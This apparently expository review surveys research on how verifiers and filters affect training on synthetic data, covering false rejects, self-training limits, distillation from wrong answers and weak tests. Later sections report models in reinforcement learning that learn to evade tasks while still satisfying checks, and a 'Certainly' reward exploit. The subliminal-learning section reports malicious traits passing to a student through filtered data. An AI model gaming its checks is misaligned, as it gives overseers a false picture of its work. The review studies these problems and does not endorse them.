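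The number of tests probably explains much of this. If one of eight tests is faulty, a correct solution can still pass seven, or 88%, and clear the lower threshold. With three tests, one faulty test lowers a correct solution's score to 67%, the same as that of a program that gives wrong output on a third of the inputs. Any threshold that accepts the correct solution then also accepts the incorrect program. Differences of a point or less on one benchmark could also be partly due to chance.

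Language models were about as good at selecting solutions as the structured tests, but they selected different ones. Their selections overlapped with those of the tests by only about a third, and the selections of two models, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, overlapped by 49%. Each of these verifiers must have left out many solutions that were useful for training. Using tests from three models instead of one improved the results by 3 points in C++ and 1 point in Java, but made them slightly worse in Python and JavaScript.

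### What human reviewers found

To find out how many good solutions the filter discarded, Gureja and colleagues took 300 Python solutions, 200 accepted by the minimal tests and 100 rejected. Less experienced programmers reviewed the tests and wrote more, and two senior programmers checked and extended their work. Of the rejected solutions, 49% passed the less experienced programmers' tests.

The agreement between the two sets of tests suggests that the minimal tests hardly separated right solutions from wrong ones, even though this looks like a very strict verifier. Cohen's kappa was 0.07, barely better than chance. For kappa to be that low, only about 57% of the accepted solutions can have passed the programmers' tests. If the filter accepts two thirds of all solutions, as in the sample, its recall is about 0.70 and its false-accept rate about 0.63, which makes the ratio R/F only 1.1.

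The programmers' tests were not perfect either. They focused on unusual inputs and error handling, and may have required behaviour that the problem descriptions didn't mention. Among the solutions whose original tests the reviewers considered correct, kappa was still only 0.09. A solution that fails a correct test is wrong, so either the reviewers overlooked faults in those tests or their own tests missed some bugs.

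### Why random false rejects did no harm

Gureja and colleagues found that correctness still mattered, even with such a poor verifier. They trained separately on two sets of 41,000 solutions to the same problems. Solutions in one set passed 85% of their tests on average, while those in the other passed 5%. Training on the first set gave a score 3 points higher.

Swapping failing solutions for passing ones throughout the dataset gained 3 points, while moving a fifth of the dataset from easy to hard problems gained 6. A stricter filter that removes a few more wrong solutions but also drops many hard problems can therefore make the model worse. However, the two figures come from separate experiments. Correctness may also matter more elsewhere, because DeepSeek-V3 is far better at programming than the model that learned from it, so even its failed solutions probably contained useful code.

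Randomly rejecting correct programs did no harm in Zhou and colleagues' experiment because another correct program for the same problem replaced each rejected one. In Gureja and colleagues' datasets, the replacement could come from any problem, and with stricter filters it more often came from an easy one. Language models used as verifiers would also shift the data toward easy problems, because they reject correct answers to hard problems far more often than correct answers to easy ones.

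Losing hard examples does not always hurt a model more than training on wrong answers. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) compares filtered and unfiltered data for agents that work through a command line. On its harder set of tasks, the filter discarded half of 7,100 recorded attempts, and the trained model's score rose from 53.2 to 55.4. On the easier set, it discarded more than a quarter of 35,100 attempts, and the score hardly changed (56.0 and 56.4). The gain on the harder tasks is about as large as the uncertainty in the scores, but nothing suggests that the filter discarded anything the model needed. Wrong attempts are also more common on hard tasks, so a good verifier has more to remove there.

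### How a preference grows over several rounds

When a model generates its own data for several rounds, even a mild pattern in the false rejects can become a strong one. Suppose the generator solves a type of problem by two methods equally often, and the verifier's recall is 0.8 for the first and 0.4 for the second. After filtering, the first method is twice as common as the second. If each new model uses the methods in the same proportions as its training data, the ratio is 4:1 after two rounds and 32:1 after five. A verifier that rejected 40% of all correct solutions at random would leave the ratio at 1:1 on average.

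Yi and colleagues worked out where such a process ends for linear regression, which estimates unknown coefficients from noisy data. Their verifier has its own values for the coefficients and accepts a data point if it is close enough to what those values predict. The verifier's bias is the distance between its values and the true ones, and its selectivity is how close a point has to be to be accepted.

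Their analysis treats each coefficient separately, so a single number is enough to show how it works. Say the true value is 10, but a model with little real data estimates it as 9. The model generates numbers that scatter around 9 with a standard deviation of 1. The verifier uses 10.5 as its reference value. A strict version accepts numbers within 1 of that, and a lenient version accepts numbers within 2. The average of the accepted numbers becomes the model's next estimate. With unlimited samples, the estimates are:

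| Round | Strict verifier | Lenient verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 1 | 10.1 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 10.5 | 10.1 |
| Limit | 10.5 | 10.5 |

With both verifiers, the estimate improves at first, then overshoots the true value and ends at 10.5. It gets there sooner with the strict verifier, where each round near the end leaves about 29% of the remaining distance, compared with 77% for the lenient one. With the strict verifier, stopping after one round would have given a much better estimate than continuing. Rejecting half of the numbers at random would have left the estimate at 9, since the average of the accepted numbers would not have changed.

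### Less variance, more bias

The early improvement doesn't require the model to start on a particular side of the true value. If many models each began with a different small sample of real data, their estimates would scatter around 10. Filtering pulls all of them towards 10.5, so they scatter less. The scatter is the variance of the estimates, and the error of their average is the bias. A round of filtering improves the expected result if it reduces variance by more than it increases squared bias.

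For an unbiased verifier, Yi and colleagues' formula for the expected squared error of one coefficient after one round is roughly

σ² (m/n + m²/μ²),

compared with σ²/μ² before it. Here σ² is the variance of the noise, μ² measures how much real data the model started with, n is the number of accepted samples, and m is a number between 0 and 1 that is smaller for stricter verifiers. The first term shrinks as more samples pass. The second doesn't, so even a perfect verifier with unlimited samples leaves some of the original error after one round. With m = 0.7, it leaves 49%. A biased verifier adds a further error that extra samples can't remove.

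Yi and colleagues proved that, over many rounds, the estimate converges to the verifier's reference values, provided the number of accepted samples keeps growing. With an unbiased verifier, these are the true values. A slightly biased verifier usually improves the model at first, but the gain then levels off or partly reverses. A badly biased one can leave the model worse than it was. The verifier's strictness affects only how fast the estimate converges. In a simulation with eight coefficients and 60 rounds, the estimates moved to the biased verifier's values as predicted, and faster when the verifier was stricter.

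### Handwritten digits and news summaries

In their image experiment, for example, the model started with only 500 real pictures of digits, and the verifier was a second network trained to tell real pictures from generated ones. After each round, the researchers kept the 10% of pictures of each digit that the verifier rated most realistic. They set the quota per digit because the digits easiest to draw would otherwise have dominated the data.

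After 40 rounds, the best model had a Fréchet Inception Distance of 21.17. This measures how much generated pictures differ from real ones, so lower is better. A model trained directly on all 60,000 real pictures reached 17.56. Much of the improvement came from information the generator didn't have, since the best verifier had trained on all 60,000 pictures. Verifiers trained on fewer real pictures gave smaller gains that ended sooner, and some made the model worse.

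Yi and colleagues attribute the final plateau partly to the small starting set and partly to the verifier, which more often rejected the kinds of picture that were harder to generate. The quota protected each digit but not the unusual ways of writing it. A developer can set quotas only for classes already labeled in the data.

The other experiment repeated Feng and colleagues' news-summary experiment over 15 rounds, with a much smaller model of 135 million parameters. In each round the model trained on the eighth of its own summaries that shared the most words with the professional ones. Its score rose over the early rounds and then levelled off, while without a filter it fluctuated around its starting value. The gain was small, since all the scores in Yi and colleagues' plot lie between about 0.145 and 0.165. The researchers scored the final summaries by the same word overlap they had used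 to select the training data, so a model that copied the right words into poor summaries would still have scored well. The experiment therefore couldn't have revealed much harm from the verifier's bias.

### When stricter filtering removes the useful questions

The result that selectivity affects only speed depends on an assumption much like Zhou and colleagues' fixed number of rows per problem. Yi and colleagues keep the same number of accepted samples for every coefficient, however many the verifier rejects, so no part of the problem can drop out of the data.

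Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, removed this assumption by drawing the questions at random and letting the filter determine which ones remain. Their verifier is unbiased, accepting any answer within a set distance of the true one, but a stricter threshold can still give a worse model.

Training on filtered answers can leave a model's mistake uncorrected. Suppose the true rule is y = 2x, but the model has learned y = 2.2x and answers without any randomness. The verifier accepts answers within 0.5 of the truth. The model's error is 0.2x, so the verifier accepts its answers for values of x up to 2.5 and rejects them beyond that, which removes the questions that would have exposed the mistake. Every accepted point lies exactly on the line y = 2.2x, so training on those points gives the same line again.

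Randomness in the answers can fix this. At x = 5 the model's usual answer is 11, which the verifier rejects. If the model's answers vary with a standard deviation of 1, some fall between 9.5 and 10.5 and pass, and training on them moves the line towards the truth. Sheen and Zhou find that a moderate amount of this noise lowers the error and too much raises it. They compare this noise to the randomness in how a language model samples tokens. Many developers save memory by updating only some of the model's parameters during training. In that case, tightening the threshold lowers the error at first but raises it once too few samples pass.

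A linear model is much simpler than a language model, which may also get better at hard questions by training on easy ones. But the example applies to filters with perfect recall as well as to strict ones, and it explains why a model can learn very little even from a clean dataset.

Yi and colleagues' verifier also stays the same from round to round, unlike a model that checks its own work. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) considers a model that is retrained on the code it approves. If the model comes to approve everything it writes, or gives all of it the same score, filtering becomes mathematically identical to no filtering and no longer protects against model collapse.

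### Whether filtering adds new abilities

A filter can select only from what the generator writes. Training on the filtered data may still teach the model something new over several rounds, if each round lets it solve slightly harder problems. Researchers often test for this by giving the original and trained models many attempts per problem. If training has only made rare solutions more common, the original model should solve about as many problems as the trained one, given enough attempts.

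Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, ran this test with an exact verifier, so false rejects could not affect the outcome. In each task, a model saw two examples of how a program changes names, dates or email addresses, and had to write the program. A model with 4 billion parameters trained for two rounds on those of its own programs that also worked on further examples it hadn't seen. The table gives the percentage of 200 easy and 200 hard tasks that each model solved at least once.

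| | Easy, 8 attempts | Easy, 64 attempts | Hard, 8 attempts | Hard, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 46.0 | 68.0 | 38.0 | 57.5 |
| After two rounds | 53.0 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 52.5 |

The trained model did better than the original with eight attempts but worse with 64. The models from three further training runs also all did worse than the original with 64 attempts. When given 64 attempts instead of eight, the original model solved another 22% of the easy tasks, but the trained model solved only another 8.5%, and it had become more likely to repeat the same few programs. The improvement per round also shrank, from 7.2 points to 1.9 on the easy tasks and from 5.1 to 2.8 on the hard ones, averaged over the four runs.

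Training on accepted answers therefore makes a model lose rare solutions even when the verifier is perfect, and false rejects that follow a pattern add to the loss. Strozzi cautions that this result comes from one small model, one type of task and two rounds, and suggests that a different kind of verifier might behave differently. He also discusses ProRL, a much longer course of reinforcement learning. Its developers report that the trained model solved problems the original model never solved, however many attempts it was given.

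*Phantom Gains* (2026) reports a similar limit on competition mathematics. Every problem that a model learned to solve on the first attempt through self-training was one it could already solve with more attempts. Of the problems that the model rarely or never solved before training, it solved at most 2 after self-training, compared with 8 to 11 after training on a stronger model's solutions. On the 10 problems that it had never solved before training, the difference between the two methods was too small to rule out chance.

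### When the model has to judge its own answers

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much performance is lost when the model itself replaces a perfect verifier. In their logic puzzles, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is which from what they say. Puzzles with more people are harder. Gemma 3 4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, judged each of its own solutions several times, and the researchers discarded those on which its verdicts were too divided. They then trained it to prefer the accepted solutions to the rejected ones, so unlike a plain filter, this method also used the rejected answers. The scores are percentages of puzzles solved in one attempt.

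| Training | 2–3 people | 6–8 people | All sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 10.3 | 31.0 |
| One round, own verdicts | 70.9 | 17.5 | 40.7 |
| Three rounds, own verdicts | 75.2 | 19.7 | 44.1 |
| One round, true answers | 78.4 | 21.4 | 46.6 |
| One round with own verdicts, then one with true answers | 82.4 | 30.2 | 53.2 |

Three rounds with the model's own verdicts produced a lower score than one round with the true answers. Moving from easy puzzles to harder ones raised the overall score only slightly further, to 44.8%. On the biggest puzzles, a second round with the true answers brought the score to 30.2%, while a second round with the model's own verdicts left it between 18% and 21%.

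A larger model, with 12 billion parameters and several rounds of feedback and revision for each solution, reached 52.8%, nearly matching the 53.6% from training on the true answers. A model with 1 billion parameters gained almost nothing from judging itself. Qi and colleagues conclude that such training may bring out abilities a model already has but doesn't reliably teach it to solve much harder problems. They scored only one attempt per puzzle, so their results can't show whether the gains on large puzzles came from new abilities or more reliable use of old ones.

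Clearer evidence of new abilities comes from methods that change the source of the training answers. In *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026), a model trained on adapted solutions from an outside source stayed ahead of the original on chemistry problems even when both had very many attempts. The model in *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) had no outside solutions. After training on its own direct answers to longer problems, it still solved no addition problems with numbers longer than the seven digits it had started with, and it could not find its way through grids of more than one room. When the researchers instead had it solve the parts of a longer problem and combined the results into a training answer, it reached an average of 80.9% on grids of 2 to 13 rooms. Higher recall or more samples would not have achieved this with the direct answers, because there were no correct ones for a verifier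 to accept.

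## What accepted wrong answers do to the trained model

When Zhou and colleagues trained a model on its own programs, the gain fell almost in proportion to the share of programs that were wrong. Other researchers have trained models entirely on wrong answers and kept most of the gain. Both results can be right, because wrong answers range from sound solutions with one arithmetic slip to tricks used in place of attempting the problem.

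### Five kinds of false accept

Verifiers let through at least five kinds of bad answer:

- A solution with an isolated slip is sound except for one local error, which makes the final answer wrong.
- A right answer can come from wrong reasoning, as when a solution doubles the cook's 1/4 cup for no reason and arrives at 1/2.
- A program can pass weak tests despite a bug, like the largest-number function that fails on negative numbers.
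- An answer can satisfy the check by evading the task, as when models listed labels one by one instead of finding the rule in a logic puzzle.
- An answer can be correct in everything the check examines and still carry an unwanted trait of the model that wrote it.

The false-accept rate gives a slip and an evasion the same weight, and it misses unwanted traits altogether.

### Training on wrong answers alone

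In distillation, a model called the student trains on answers from another model, the teacher. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 math problems. An answer checker accepted 22,222 solutions and rejected 25,778. The researchers trained separate students on the accepted and the rejected solutions, then tested them on five sets of math problems. The table gives average scores in percent.

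| Student | Before training | Correct solutions | Wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9 | 26.5 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1 | 42.8 | 43.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 | 39.2 | 38.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 |

Across these runs and a second set with a different training objective, training on wrong solutions produced 94.7% of the gain from training on correct ones. For Llama, the figure was lower in the runs shown here, at about 79%. Average scores on tests of general knowledge, science and programming differed by about a point between the two kinds of training data.

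Some of the rejected solutions were probably correct. The best average recall that Huang and colleagues measured for such checkers in mathematics was 0.93. At that recall, about 1,700 of the 25,778 rejected solutions would be correct, which is too few to explain the result. The set of wrong solutions also covers more hard problems, because hard problems produce more wrong solutions than easy ones, and it is 16% larger overall.

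The rejected solutions may still have been useful because much of their reasoning was correct. One problem was to find the product 8/4 × 12/8 × 16/12 and so on up to 2008/2004, in which each numerator cancels the next denominator. The rejected solution rewrites the fractions and cancels the terms correctly, but it starts counting at 2 instead of 1 and so gets 503/2 instead of 502. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that many of their wrong solutions were near misses like this one, and that their conclusion applies mainly to local errors.

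Wrong solutions also helped when added to correct ones. A student trained on 512 correct solutions scored 20.4%, and adding 2,560 wrong ones raised its score to 26.4%. The benefit shrank as the number of correct solutions grew. A developer with a strict verifier may be in this position, with few accepted solutions and a large number of rejected ones, many of them correct.

### Where wrong answers teach less

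*Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) reports similar comparisons with the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 as the teacher. On grade-school word problems, a 2-billion-parameter student reached 40% after training on 594 wrong solutions and 38% after training on 594 correct ones.

The result was very different for Countdown, a game in which the player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. Three student models reached 16% to 21% after training on 7,131 wrong solutions, and 34% to 38% after training on the same number of correct ones. The wrong solutions followed the rules but missed the target. Hitting the target is most of the task, so models probably learn much less from a solution that misses it than from a mathematics solution with a slip near the end.

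The researchers also tested the effect of bad reasoning itself. They asked the teacher for thoroughly flawed solutions to MATH problems, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with correct solutions in different proportions. The student had 2 billion parameters and solved 12% of the test problems before training.

| Training solutions | Test problems solved |
|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 23% |
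| Ordinary wrong final answers | 19% |
| 25% thoroughly flawed, the rest correct | 18% |
| 50% thoroughly flawed | 14% |
| 75% thoroughly flawed | 12% |
| All thoroughly flawed | 8% |

These are each student's best scores on the test problems at any point in training, so they somewhat overstate performance, and each percentage point represents only five problems. Even so, ordinary wrong solutions clearly improved the student, while thoroughly flawed ones left it worse than before training. Chandra and colleagues cite a similar earlier result from Havrilla and Iyer, in which models tolerated many isolated miscalculations but few errors that corrupted every later step.

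The harm from a false accept therefore varies greatly. When a quarter of the solutions were thoroughly flawed, the student lost 5 of the 11 points it would otherwise have gained, or about 45%. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, making a quarter of the programs wrong reduced the gain by about 27%. For the near misses in Yu and colleagues' data, the same share might reduce the gain by only about 1%, if the loss grows in proportion to the number of wrong solutions. The tasks and models differ too much for an exact comparison, but these differences in harm are far larger than most differences in precision between verifiers.

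### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A student must choose four courses from English, algebra, geometry, history, art and Latin, including English and at least one mathematics course. Of the nine possible programmes, three contain both mathematics courses and six contain only one.

The Gemma teacher's solution to this problem counted each of the three programmes with both mathematics courses three times and missed the other six. It still reached the correct total of nine, so it passed the check.

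Flawed reasoning may often reach the right answer by luck. Chandra and colleagues read ten accepted solutions from each of two teachers and judged four of Gemma's and two of Qwen's to be fundamentally flawed. They also read ten rejected solutions from each and found only minor problems in six of Gemma's and seven of Qwen's. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that the correctness of a final answer is only a loose guide to the quality of the reasoning. This could be one reason that training on solutions with right answers and training on solutions with wrong answers often produce similar models.

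A verifier's precision also depends heavily on whether it is measured by final answers or by reasoning. If 40% of accepted solutions have fundamentally flawed reasoning, a verifier that matches final answers perfectly has a precision of 100% for answers and 60% for reasoning. It is hard to tell from this research whether the flawed solutions harm the student, because the research also scored students by their final answers, so a student that had learned to reach right answers by bad reasoning would have lost no points.

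### Comparisons that change more than correctness

Filtering changes how many solutions remain and which problems they come from, so comparing filtered with unfiltered data can easily mislead. *Hint Tuning* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains reasoning models to write less on problems that a simpler model can solve with little or no help. Fan and colleagues compared training on all 1,000 of their solutions with training on only the 421 that reached the correct answer. Training on the full set gave 50.0% on one mathematics competition and 53.3% on another, compared with 43.3% and 33.3% for the correct solutions alone. They concluded that incorrect answers still teach reasoning.

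However, the full set had 1,000 solutions, while the filtered set had only 421. Its solutions also varied much more in length, with a standard deviation of about 36,300 tokens compared with 8,300, because the filter had mostly removed long attempts at hard problems. Each competition has only 30 problems, so the differences amount to two problems and six. Training on 421 solutions drawn at random from the full set would have shown how much of the difference came from size alone. Without that comparison, the result is as much evidence that losing hard problems hurts the model as that wrong answers help it.

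*The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (Du, Kisačanin et al., 2025) compared training Qwen2.5-32B on 50 wrong solutions and on 50 correct ones, all from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview. On 256 competition problems, the model trained on wrong solutions solved 21.2% on a single attempt, and the model trained on correct solutions solved 19.3%. Both scored 33.6% when the most common of 64 answers counted as the model's answer. Other sets of 50 correct solutions, which varied in difficulty, length and number of problems, gave between 19% and 23% on a single attempt. The small advantage of the wrong solutions is therefore probably not meaningful, but the experiment gives no sign that they did harm.

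Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion on a larger scale in *OpenThoughts*, a project to build public training data for reasoning models. They tried many ways of verifying and filtering the teacher's answers, and none significantly improved the student. They also found that QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, even though R1 scored higher on some of the target benchmarks. If the teacher is usually right, a filter has little to remove, and much of what it does remove may come from the hardest questions. A developer who can choose the teacher may therefore gain more from that choice than from a better filter.

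### Teachers smaller than their students

In most of these experiments the teacher was more capable than the student. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (Yuan, Xiao et al., 2025) used teachers that were smaller than their students. Unlike the students, the teachers had learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning. Each teacher wrote one solution per problem, and the researchers trained students on all the solutions, only the correct ones, or only the incorrect ones. The scores are averages over five benchmarks.

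| Student and teacher | Teacher's score | Student before | All | Correct only | Incorrect only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B student, 1.5B teacher | 30.9 | 30.7 | 45.6 | 50.8 | 43.8 |
| 14B student, 7B teacher | 50.5 | 35.9 | 50.0 | 53.2 | 50.3 |
| 32B student, 14B teacher | 54.7 | 38.9 | 58.7 | 59.8 | 55.9 |

(The paper's text gives 53.53 for the 14B student trained on correct solutions, but its five scores average 53.18.)

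Yuan and colleagues found that training on incorrect solutions produced large gains for every student, and they conclude that correctness isn't essential. But training on only correct solutions always produced larger gains, and it also beat training on the full set, which contained the same correct solutions plus the incorrect ones. Adding the incorrect solutions therefore made the students worse, by about 5 points for the smallest student and 1 point for the largest.

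Correct-only and incorrect-only training are harder to compare because the sets differ in size. A teacher that solves 78% of its problems produces 3.5 times as many correct solutions as incorrect ones, and the incorrect ones come from harder problems. The incorrect solutions may have trained the student well given how few there were. Chance also affects the scores, since the models attempted each test problem only once and one of the benchmarks has only 40 problems. That benchmark accounts for 4 points of the 7-point gap between correct-only and incorrect-only training for the 7B student.

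The two larger teachers were smaller than their students but scored about 15 points higher than the students did before training. The 1.5B teacher scored no better than its student. For that pair, training on incorrect solutions produced 65% of the gain from training on correct ones, compared with 83% and 81% for the other two pairs. Three pairs are weak evidence, but the pattern suggests that correctness matters more as the teacher's advantage shrinks.

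### Why distillation tolerates mistakes

A capable teacher's wrong solution contains many correct steps. If one of 40 steps is wrong, training on the solution gives the student 39 good examples and one bad one, although the later steps may build on the mistake. A check on the final answer discards all 40. This explains why nearly correct solutions are useful and thoroughly flawed ones are not, and it fits the poor results on Countdown.

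But valid steps can't be the whole explanation, because solutions written by people also contain many of them, and training on those solutions helps surprisingly little. Du and colleagues asked experienced competition solvers to write out their reasoning in detail for the same 50 problems. Over four rounds of revision, the model trained on these solutions never scored above 5.5%. It scored about the same with no training and 20 worked examples in its prompt, and it scored 21.2% when trained on the reasoning model's wrong solutions.

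The way a solution is written matters. Chandra and colleagues had the Gemma teacher reword human solutions to MATH problems while keeping their content. This raised a 9-billion-parameter student's score from 30% to 37%, compared with 34% for the teacher's own correct solutions. Superficial markers of reasoning seem to matter less. When Du and colleagues deleted the ten most common phrases such as "but wait" from the reasoning model's solutions, the trained model's score hardly changed.

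Yu and colleagues argue that student models mainly learn to organise their existing knowledge into long, structured reasoning. In a test that strongly supports this, they took students trained on wrong solutions and retested them on the same problems. The 4-billion-parameter student's score rose from 13.1% to 34.6%, close to the 36.4% reached with correct solutions, whereas memorising the wrong answers should have lowered it. Students also improved about as much when they trained only on problems they could already solve.

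A model that trains on its own answers has much less of this to gain, because it already writes in its own style. A filter mainly adds information about which of its answers are right. That would explain why wrong programs helped so little in Zhou and colleagues' self-training experiment, while wrong solutions from a capable teacher helped nearly as much as correct ones. None of these studies compares distillation and self-training on the same problems, so the explanation remains untested.

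Gupta and Joshi describe another experiment that supports the same conclusion, in which researchers replaced answer keys in reinforcement learning with the model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points with 10% of the keys replaced and by 9.8 points with all of them replaced. The trained models also solved fewer problems than the original model when both had several attempts. The results on distillation therefore offer little reassurance to a developer who filters a model's own output.

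### Bugs that weak tests miss

Weak tests accept the same buggy program every time, and *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* examines how such errors affect reinforcement learning. The experiment was preregistered, with its main predictions and analyses fixed in advance. It used a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model and 250 problems from MBPP. One version of the model was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per problem, and the other for passing a separate set of about 105 per problem. Each version had five training runs of 400 steps.

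The version with the weaker tests earned 8.37 points more reward in training. When both versions were scored on new problems with the larger set of tests, the version with the weaker tests did only 0.20 points worse, and the upper limit on the estimated difference was 0.75 points. Two other small models gave similar results. Most of the extra reward therefore came from the tests being easier, and there was no measurable loss of ability.

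The researcher audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger test set and confirmed real bugs in 47.6% of them, with an interval from 36% to 61%. In the rest, the larger set often rejected acceptable code or used inputs that the problem didn't allow. The figure was 68.8% at first and fell as the researcher inspected the programs more closely and ruled out more of the apparent bugs.

Training also didn't teach the models to exploit the tests. The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger set stayed at about 15% throughout training. Before training, the models already made the same kinds of mistake on most of the affected problems. The largest group of buggy programs contained 55 different programs and showed no sign of deliberate trickery. Each bug also earns a reward only on its own problem, whereas the word "Certainly" in Egashira and colleagues' experiment earned one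 on every problem.

The result doesn't show that buggy programs are harmless. If 15% of the rewarded programs failed the larger set and about half of those had real bugs, then about 7% were wrong. Both versions gained only about 2 to 3 points on new MBPP problems and less on a second benchmark. If wrong programs reduced the gain in proportion to their share of the data, as in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the loss would be at most about 0.2 points. That is close to the difference the study found, but too small for the study to detect. The harm might be clearer in a longer run with more to gain.

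Training with weak tests may have done slight harm on the 47 new problems whose original tests were weakest, where that version ended 1.6 points behind. Five problems accounted for most of the gap, and it didn't clearly appear in the other two models.

Before training, the researcher had the model write 16 programs for each problem and counted the false accepts, which passed the original tests but failed the larger set. These counts predicted which problems would later have wrong programs rewarded, with a rank correlation of 0.80. A developer can use the same counts to find the problems whose tests most need repair. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removes about half of the false accepts.

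### Answers that evade the task

Unlike a bug, an evasion can work on many problems, so a model that learns one can reuse it. Gupta and Joshi summarise an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues in which six models first trained on another model's solutions, only 1.2% of which evaded the task. The models then went through reinforcement learning with a check that such evasions could satisfy. Within 100 steps, two models, both from the Qwen family, had started evading tasks, and their ability to solve the actual tasks collapsed. The others, including Llama-3.1-8B, evaded tasks rarely or never.

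By the usual measure this dataset was clean, about as clean as the answers the Hugging Face checker accepted on Skywork-OR1. An audit of 100 randomly chosen solutions would miss a behaviour this rare about 30% of the time.

The experiment doesn't establish how much the training data increased the chance of this behaviour. Two of the eight models that went straight to reinforcement learning also learned to evade the task, which is not very different from two of the six trained on the data first. The outcomes differed more, since the two that went straight to reinforcement learning stopped improving but did not collapse. Imitation had probably made the evasion easier to find, and reinforcement learning then strengthened it. Filtering carries less risk if no reinforcement learning follows, though the model would still have learned the behaviour from its examples.

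Khalifa and colleagues could remove the inherited behaviour by filtering the original solutions on whether they had really solved the task. It therefore makes sense to screen separately for solutions that evade the task, even if this rejects some genuine ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* also cites research in which a model that learned to cheat on its training tasks later misbehaved more broadly. Ordinary bugs are probably less likely to have that effect, because they don't resemble cheating.

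### Correct answers with an unwanted trait

Even a verifier that judges correctness perfectly can let through data that passes on an unwanted trait. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a trait, had it write data with no apparent connection to that trait, and trained a student model on the data. For example, a teacher that preferred owls wrote lists of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too.

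Another of their experiments closely resembles rejection sampling. The teacher, a model that had become broadly malicious after fine-tuning on insecure code, wrote step-by-step solutions to grade-school word problems. The researchers discarded every solution with a wrong final answer, then used a language model to screen out any that showed signs of malice. The student trained on the remaining solutions still gave malicious answers to open-ended questions unrelated to mathematics more often than students trained on solutions from ordinary teachers.

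Every solution in that dataset had a correct final answer, so a stricter answer check would have changed nothing. The signal seems to lie in statistical patterns across many solutions, which neither the answer check nor the screening model could detect in a single solution.

The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and the student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues also proved, for a simplified case, that if a teacher and a student start from the same parameters, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. Choosing a teacher from another model family should therefore reduce the risk.

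Self-training doesn't allow that choice, since the generator and the model being trained share their origins. Usually this adds no new trait, because the generator can pass on only what it already has. But a generator can pick up an unwanted trait in an early round, perhaps from a few evasive answers. Restarting from the original model in every round, as Zelikman and colleagues and Singh and colleagues did, may not remove such a trait, because the restarted model still trains on the generator's answers and shares the generator's starting parameters. Cloud and colleagues found that traits pass from one model to another under these conditions.
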